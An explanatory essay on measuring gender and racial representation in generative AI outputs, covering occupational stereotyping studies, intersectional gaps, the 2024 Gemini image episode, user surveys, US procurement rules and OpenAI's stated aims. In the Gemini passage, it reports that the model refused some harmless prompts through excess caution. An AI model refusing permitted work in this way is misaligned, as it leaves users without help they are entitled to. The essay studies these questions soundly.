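Raising the number of women in a model's output doesn't necessarily weaken the association between gender and particular jobs. Chen and colleagues asked ten language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma and Llama, to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations, each in a new session, and inferred gender from the character's name. This method was right for 98.8% of a hand-labelled sample of 3,000 stories.

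At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. The models' share of women was, on average, 14 to 29 percentage points above the labour statistics. Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most male to most female for each model, and compared each ranking with one from the labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women.

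They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, tau is the proportion of job pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders.

| Model | Agreement with labour statistics | Agreement with stereotype ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 |
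| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.62 | 0.72 |

All ten models were closer to the stereotype ratings than to the labour statistics, by 0.03 to 0.12. For Gemma 2 27B, this gap means that about 86% of pairs were in the same order as in the stereotype ratings, compared with about 81% for the labour statistics.

The direction is consistent, but the differences are small, and Chen and colleagues don't test whether they are larger than chance would produce. The labour statistics also use coarser categories, which could account for some of the difference. For example, they combine writers and authors, while the ratings list them separately. It is clearer that the models greatly increased the number of women while largely preserving the order of jobs that both references share.

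If the model matched the labour statistics exactly in every job, its ranking of jobs would be the same as the workforce's, which would remove the extra stereotyping. Equal shares in every job would remove the ranking altogether. The result is a reason for caution about corrections that add women everywhere. Chen and colleagues suspect that training meant to make models more helpful and less biased added women in this way, because male characters led 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, which predates such training. GPT-2 XL is also much older and weaker than the other models, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

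### Correct shares with a group missing

A model can have the right shares of women and of Black people and still never show a Black woman. Suppose that half of an occupation's workers are women and a fifth are Black, in the same proportion among women and men. The remaining workers are all white. Of 100 people:

| | Workforce | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | 0 |
| Black men | 10 | 20 |
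| White women | 40 | 50 |
| White men | 40 | 30 |
| **All women** | **50** | **50** |
| **All Black people** | **20** | **20** |

Separate audits of gender and race would both show a perfect match, but comparing all four gender-race groups gives a total variation distance of 20 percentage points.

Separate shares for gender and race only limit the share of each combination. If women's share is *g* and a racial group's share is *r*, women from that group can make up anywhere from max(0, *g* + *r* − 1) to min(*g*, *r*) of the total, so there can be none whenever *g* and *r* add up to 100% or less. Women are 49.8% of US residents, and non-Hispanic white people are 57.8%. A model could match both figures, and the share of every other racial category, even if every woman it depicted was non-Hispanic white.

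Checking each combination of attributes takes more outputs. A group that should be 10% of the outputs will be absent from a batch of 30 only about 4% of the time by chance, so its absence suggests that the model underrepresents it. For a group that should be 1%, the same confidence requires about 300 outputs, and for one that should be 0.1%, about 3,000. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that harms often concentrate in such combinations, while benchmarks average over groups or test one attribute at a time. They ask evaluators to declare, in a Fairness Card, which combinations they tested and the minimum number of outputs for each.

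### Measuring without a reference distribution

Some of these checks don't require any statistics about the world. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, sort the ways of measuring such harms in image tagging, where software attaches descriptive words to pictures. Evaluators can look for particular bad outputs, compare distributions or accuracy between groups, change one feature of the input and see what else changes, or examine the system's internal workings. They can use any of these methods for stereotyping, demeaning or erasure, and no single one is definitive. Applied to generative models, the methods differ in what they take from outside the model:

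| What the evaluator checks | Outside data needed |
|---|---|
| Slurs and other demeaning content | None, but someone must decide in advance what counts |
| Refusal rates for different groups | None |
| Portraits of "a man" and "a woman" | None to find a difference, photographs to see if the model exaggerates it |
| Generation quality for each group | Real pictures or texts of each group |
| Combinations of gender and race | None to find a complete absence, joint statistics to find a shortage |
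| Rankings of occupations by gender | Labour statistics and stereotype ratings |

The narrow range of jobs that GPT-2 gave women also belongs partly in the first category. Anyone can count the jobs it gave each sex, but judging whether it restricted women's jobs more than the labour market does requires official figures.

Equal quality compares a model's outputs for each group with real examples of that group, so it depends on outside data even though it doesn't need the right shares of women and men. If real biographies of women contain more about their marriages than biographies of men do, a model that reproduces both perfectly has a divergence of zero for each group and passes. The criterion therefore has the same weakness as matching labour statistics, because accurate data can record an injustice.

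Using a different data source doesn't remove the difficulty. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) adds a second benchmark to labour statistics, the first ten Google images for each occupation, but web images also reflect how people have chosen to depict one another.

Comparing groups only with each other requires no outside data, but it makes equality the standard. Weinmann and colleagues count any significant difference between men and women as presentational bias. Yet they cite research on a century of school yearbooks in which women smiled more than men. Someone who took those photographs as the reference could call women's wider smiles in generated pictures accurate, or ask only whether the models exaggerate them. Anyone who still objected to the smiles would have to argue that generated pictures shouldn't repeat a convention that makes women look subordinate. That argument may well be right,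 but measuring smiles can't establish it.

Equality can also be the wrong standard for portrayal. Katzman and colleagues point out that forcing a system to describe different groups in the same way can deny the role group membership plays in people's lives. In their example, a system tags a picture of women marching for the vote only as "people", "walking" and "street". A language model that wrote interchangeable stories about Black and white Americans in 1950s Alabama would pass a test of equal portrayal but leave out segregation.

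Katzman and colleagues think a system's intended use can at least partly settle such conflicts. Developers of a tagging system for social media might remove words that risk stereotyping or demeaning people. Developers of a system that describes pictures for blind users might keep the same words, because leaving a group out would be worse than an occasional mistake.

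## When matching the statistics is the right aim

For some requests, a generative model should match real-world statistics. If a user asks what proportion of American chief executives are women, the answer should be 33%, and if she asks for a simulated sample of those executives, about a third should be women. An open request for an illustration of a chief executive is harder, because the user hasn't said whether she wants a typical executive or any executive. Richter and colleagues draw a distinction that helps separate these cases. A system is truthful if its output corresponds to the facts and honest if its output reflects what it learned from its training data, but whether it is fair depends on moral considerations that may diverge from both.

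### Factual questions and historical scenes

A factual question has a right answer, and a model should give it every time. Suppose 33% of executives are women. A model whose answers average 33% but range from 10% to 60% is usually wrong. A picture can also answer a factual question. If a teacher asks for a picture of ten executives that shows the real ratio of women to men, three should be women. A picture with five would misinform her class, even if the developer meant well. Truthfulness is the main standard here, though fairness also matters if a model is less accurate about some groups than others.

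Some historical prompts, such as "the founding fathers", refer to particular people. The reference distribution then describes those people, so nobody has to choose a wider population. Accuracy can also require more variety than a user expects. If a tenth of a ship's crew were Black, a picture of the crew showing only white sailors would be wrong.

Google's Gemini app failed at such prompts in February 2024, when users discovered that it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis that nobody had asked for (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *FACT-OR-FAIR*). Google paused Gemini's images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) then explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not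 show a range". He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. He called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

Raghavan wrote that people who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want to see a range of people, but that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate response. He didn't propose any statistic for the open-ended requests. The episode is good evidence against applying the same variety to every prompt, but it doesn't show that pictures of dog walkers should match a survey of dog owners.

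Historical errors can be unfair as well as untrue. Richter and colleagues find the pictures of minority soldiers in Nazi uniforms morally repellent because the regime killed members of those minorities. A historically accurate picture can also be unfair, since a model could depict the right soldiers and glorify them.

### Simulated workforces and survey samples

A researcher might ask a model for 1,000 fictional chief executives in order to estimate how real ones would respond to a proposed rule. These characters stand in for an actual population, so their shares need to match it. Suppose 60% of female executives and 40% of male executives support the rule. Support among all chief executives is then

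0.33 × 60% + 0.67 × 40% = 46.6%

A sample with equal shares would put support at 50%. An all-female sample, like the one the most skewed of Zheng and colleagues' six models produced, would put it at 60% and make a minority look like a clear majority.

A sample of simulated people can match real gender shares and still misrepresent opinions. If opinions also depend on age and company size, the sample needs the right combinations of all three, and each simulated person has to answer as a real one would.

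Researchers sometimes have a reason to depart from the population shares even here. A matched sample of 1,000 US residents would include only about two Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders, which is too few to learn anything about the group. A researcher could generate 100 instead and then weight each group's average answer *ȳ*(*a*) by its population share *P*(*a*):

estimate = Σ *P*(*a*)*ȳ*(*a*)

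The sample no longer matches the population, but the estimate still gives each group its proper weight. Someone testing whether a web form accepts every kind of name would also want the extra people, but wouldn't need the weights.

In a simulation, matching real-world statistics mainly improves accuracy. It affects fairness through what people do with the results. A transport planner who relies on a sample with too few disabled people may overlook their needs, although a planner with a perfect sample could overlook them too.

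### The case for accuracy in illustrations

The case for matching the statistics is strong even for an open request like "a CEO", which has no right answer, partly because the same rule works for every kind of request. Showing the people the prompt describes in their real proportions gives white men for the founding fathers, one-third women for American chief executives and mostly women for nurses. A policy of showing a range of people needs exceptions, and Google's failure to provide for them led to the Gemini images.

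Accurate shares also suit many uses that a prompt doesn't mention. A picture may end up beside a news article about company boards, where readers could take it as a rough guide to who sits on them. Accuracy also matters for trust, because someone who learns that a developer has adjusted pictures to promote a social goal, however worthy, may wonder whether it has also adjusted answers to factual questions.

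The single rule works well for the founding fathers because the prompt identifies them. It is harder to apply to "a CEO", where someone still has to choose between the possible targets. The rule is most useful to a developer who already has a reason to choose current job holders as the target.

### Does accuracy limit diversity?

Huang and colleagues prove a trade-off between accuracy and diversity. They collected 19 US economic, social and health statistics, such as unemployment, voter turnout and diabetes, and wrote two kinds of query about each. Factual queries ask which gender or racial group has the highest or lowest rate. Open queries describe a situation involving individuals, such as a security guard who has to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in shoplifting. Huang and colleagues want accurate answers to the factual queries and random answers to the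 open ones, on the principle that a statistic about a group shouldn't determine how anyone judges its members.

Let *a* be the proportion of answers that name the correct group. The diversity score is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if they all name the same group and 1 if they name every group equally often. With *k* groups to choose from, diversity can be at most

*g*ₖ(*a*) = −[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

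With two groups and 80% accuracy, diversity can be at most about 0.72, because 80% of the answers name the correct group and only 20% can name the other. With four groups at the same accuracy, the limit is 0.52, and with perfect accuracy there is no diversity.

The proof requires both scores to come from the same answers, but in their main results Huang and colleagues take accuracy from the factual queries and fairness from the open ones. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the pair. GPT-4o named the right gender in 95.6% of the factual queries, which would cap its diversity on those queries at about 0.26, but its fairness score on the open queries about gender was 98.4%. A model can correctly identify which group has the higher rate without using that information in its answers about a stranger. The bound doesn't imply that making illustrations more varied must make a model less accurate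 on factual questions.

Accuracy here also differs from matching, because a correct answer names only the group with the highest rate, while a match reproduces every group's share. Matching reduces diversity more when a job is more skewed. On the same entropy measure, a model that made 33% of its chief executives women would score 0.91, and one that made 8% of its firefighters women would score 0.40.

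The fairness score combines entropy with a second measure, which is highest when a model's answers are the same whether the query asks for the highest or the lowest rate. A model that answered "male" to everything would therefore have no diversity but a perfect fairness score. Huang and colleagues accept this result because such a model doesn't associate either gender with good or bad outcomes. The score would be a poor standard for illustrations, where people often complain that a model draws only men.

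Companies have since replaced the models in this experiment, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DALL-E 3, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. One result still suggests a useful test. When given the true statistic before an open query about who was most likely to have some outcome, GPT-4o picked a person of the gender with the higher rate 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. Accurate information about a group can influence a model's judgement of individuals, as it can a doctor's.

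### What users prefer

The best evidence that people want accurate illustrations comes from Richter and colleagues, who surveyed 719 people in the United States. Participants first estimated 15 statistics. Six were the shares of men or women among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, thieves, terrorists and "kindergartners" (apparently kindergarten teachers), and the other nine were there to disguise the survey's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of one of these six groups. Each image showed ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and the participant chose the mix that seemed most appropriate.

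In 26% of responses, the preferred share matched the participant's own estimate of the real share. Only 5% chose equal numbers of men and women when they believed the real numbers were unequal, and 12% wanted the smaller gender to be the majority. Another 14% chose ten people of the majority gender although they knew the group was mixed. These participants seem to have wanted a typical example, so they preferred a more skewed split than the statistics show.

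Richter and colleagues regard 26% as a minimum, because many other participants missed their earlier estimate by just ten points and may have forgotten it. That is plausible, but forgetting alone can't explain the answers about chief executives, because it should have produced errors in both directions. For chief executives, 43% of participants chose a more balanced mix than they believed to be real while keeping men in the majority, and only 12% chose a less balanced one.

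On average, preferences for firefighters, kindergartners and thieves didn't differ significantly from participants' estimates. Preferences for chief executives, nurses and terrorists were closer to balance than the estimates, by about 14 points for chief executives and 10 for nurses. Women and men answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

Participants compared the images with their own beliefs, which were often some way from the labour statistics:

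| Share of women | Labour statistics | Participants' average estimate | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 33% | 20% | About 34% |
| Firefighters | 8% | 18% | Close to 18% |
| Nurses | 87% | 76% | About 65% |

For chief executives, participants' preferred share of women is almost the same as the official share, but only because two differences cancel. Participants thought there were fewer women than official statistics show, but wanted more than they thought there were. They may have been picturing large companies, since women run only about 10% of the Fortune 500. For nurses, both differences lower the preferred share, so a model that matched the labour statistics exactly would show about 22 points more women than participants preferred. The survey supports matching what people believe about the world, with some movement towards balance in certain jobs, rather than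 matching official figures.

Richter and colleagues also say the result doesn't settle the ethical question. They write that "user preferences alone cannot determine what is ethically appropriate", and suggest that people might change their minds after thinking about the principles behind each option. They surveyed only Americans and asked only about gender, so their results don't show what people want from pictures that also vary by race or disability.

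### Who has to justify the choice?

Richter and colleagues suggest that statistical alignment could serve as a benchmark, and add that deviations from such a standard "would need to be justified explicitly". They don't say when it should be the standard. On a stronger view, departing from the statistics always needs more justification than matching them.

There is a good argument for the stronger view. People normally have to justify knowingly misdescribing a group, but not describing it accurately. Official figures also at least come from outside the company, whereas a developer who changes the shares uses its influence over a very large audience, often without the audience's knowledge, to promote a view that many of them may reject.

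The best reply is that a model can be faithful to the facts only when the request is about particular facts. Factual questions and prompts about the founding fathers meet that condition, so anyone who wants to depart from the facts in those cases has to justify it. But a request to draw "a CEO" doesn't specify a typical current CEO. A developer who matches the labour statistics has to interpret it that way first, and she needs a reason for that interpretation just as she would for any other.

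Generative models don't match real-world statistics by default. DALL-E 2 drew almost no female chief executives, so a developer who wanted 33% would have to steer it, just as she would to get 50%. She couldn't defend the 33% figure by saying that she hadn't interfered.

A defender of the stronger view can answer that the interpretation isn't arbitrary if most users share it, and can cite the survey as evidence. This is a fair point, and a developer who ignores users' expectations should explain why. But the developer owes users that explanation because of their expectations, so the statistics have no special status. A developer whose model showed 87% of nurses as women would owe the survey's participants an explanation too.

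Richter and colleagues' recommendation fits this narrower conclusion. They think designers may reasonably put an ideal ahead of users' preferences, but should then state their value judgements openly. For open illustrations, it seems right to ask the same of everyone who sets a default, including those who choose the labour statistics. Telling users about a default is more important when it would surprise them.

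### US procurement rules

The US government has written part of this dispute into its rules for buying AI. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must be truthful when users seek "factual information or analysis", give priority to historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.
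- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode ideological judgements in the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI. Its leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. These are historical cases, and the order gives no labour statistics or other reference distribution for open-ended prompts.

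It is therefore unclear how the order applies to a request for a story about "a CEO". The truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts, which an open request for a story arguably isn't. A hidden instruction to make half of all executives women could well violate the neutrality principle. An instruction to make a third of them women would also manipulate representation if it were hidden, but it is unclear from the order whether that would be ideological. Disclosing the instruction would help in either case. The order focuses more on developers' intent and disclosure than on the resulting shares, so whether the shares match labour statistics wouldn't by itself determine compliance.

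Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance for agencies in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for:

- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards, which summarise how a developer trained and tested a product
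- resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies that want more can request system prompts and the results of bias evaluations, but Vought doesn't require any comparison with population statistics. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

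By October 2026, several agencies had turned the guidance into binding terms. The Department of Energy (2026) adopted a mandatory department-wide policy in May. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued a contract clause that became mandatory on October 19. The clause was milder than earlier drafts. The agency cut the list of principles and instead required "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret this phrase very differently. On October 20, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials contract templates and a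 reminder that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

A rule requiring outputs to match the population might face legal trouble in the United States. Mucher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has rejected "racial balancing", which means adjusting representation to mirror the make-up of the surrounding community. They also argue that a public institution could be compelling speech if it made AI companies meet demographic targets. The ruling they cite concerned university admissions, so it is unclear whether it applies to invented people. They think an audit that reports how outputs differ from census data, without setting a target, is legally safer.

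### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's stated and reported aims for open prompts have changed several times. In 2022 it announced that DALL-E 2's pictures of people would reflect the diversity of the world's population, according to *ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026). With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before generating an image, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains. Popular AI cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of instructions that Leben obtained from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions called for depicting people of different ancestries with "EQUAL probability", a rule that had disappeared by the following month.

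OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says there is no single "correct" demographic balance. The company wanted its new image generator to show "a relevant range of possibilities" rather than always the most common demographics. It acknowledged that the results might not match the population of any particular region, and hoped eventually to adapt them to each user's location.

OpenAI separately tested prompts with a fixed answer, such as "the founding fathers". For these, 97% of the new model's images showed people with the expected attributes, up from 92% for DALL-E 3. OpenAI still expected the model to comply if a user explicitly asked for something historically inaccurate. Google drew much the same distinction after the Gemini episode, aiming for accuracy on specific prompts and variety on open ones.

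To measure variety, OpenAI repeated each open prompt 20 times. Only 46% of the prompts for a single person produced more than one gender, and 79% of the people were men. A model that matched the firefighting workforce, which is 8% women, would include at least one woman in 81% of batches of 20. Firefighting is an unusually male job, so for most occupations, accurate shares would have produced more variety than OpenAI's model did. At that stage, developers who wanted accuracy and developers who wanted diversity would often have made the same correction.

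OpenAI's more recent documents don't show whether it still has this aim. Neither the April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the September 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* includes a goal or a test for how the model depicts people when a prompt leaves their gender or race open. Both concentrate on harmful content, biological risks and ways to identify AI-generated images. A federal agency that relied on the September card couldn't learn from it whom the product draws as "a CEO", or why.
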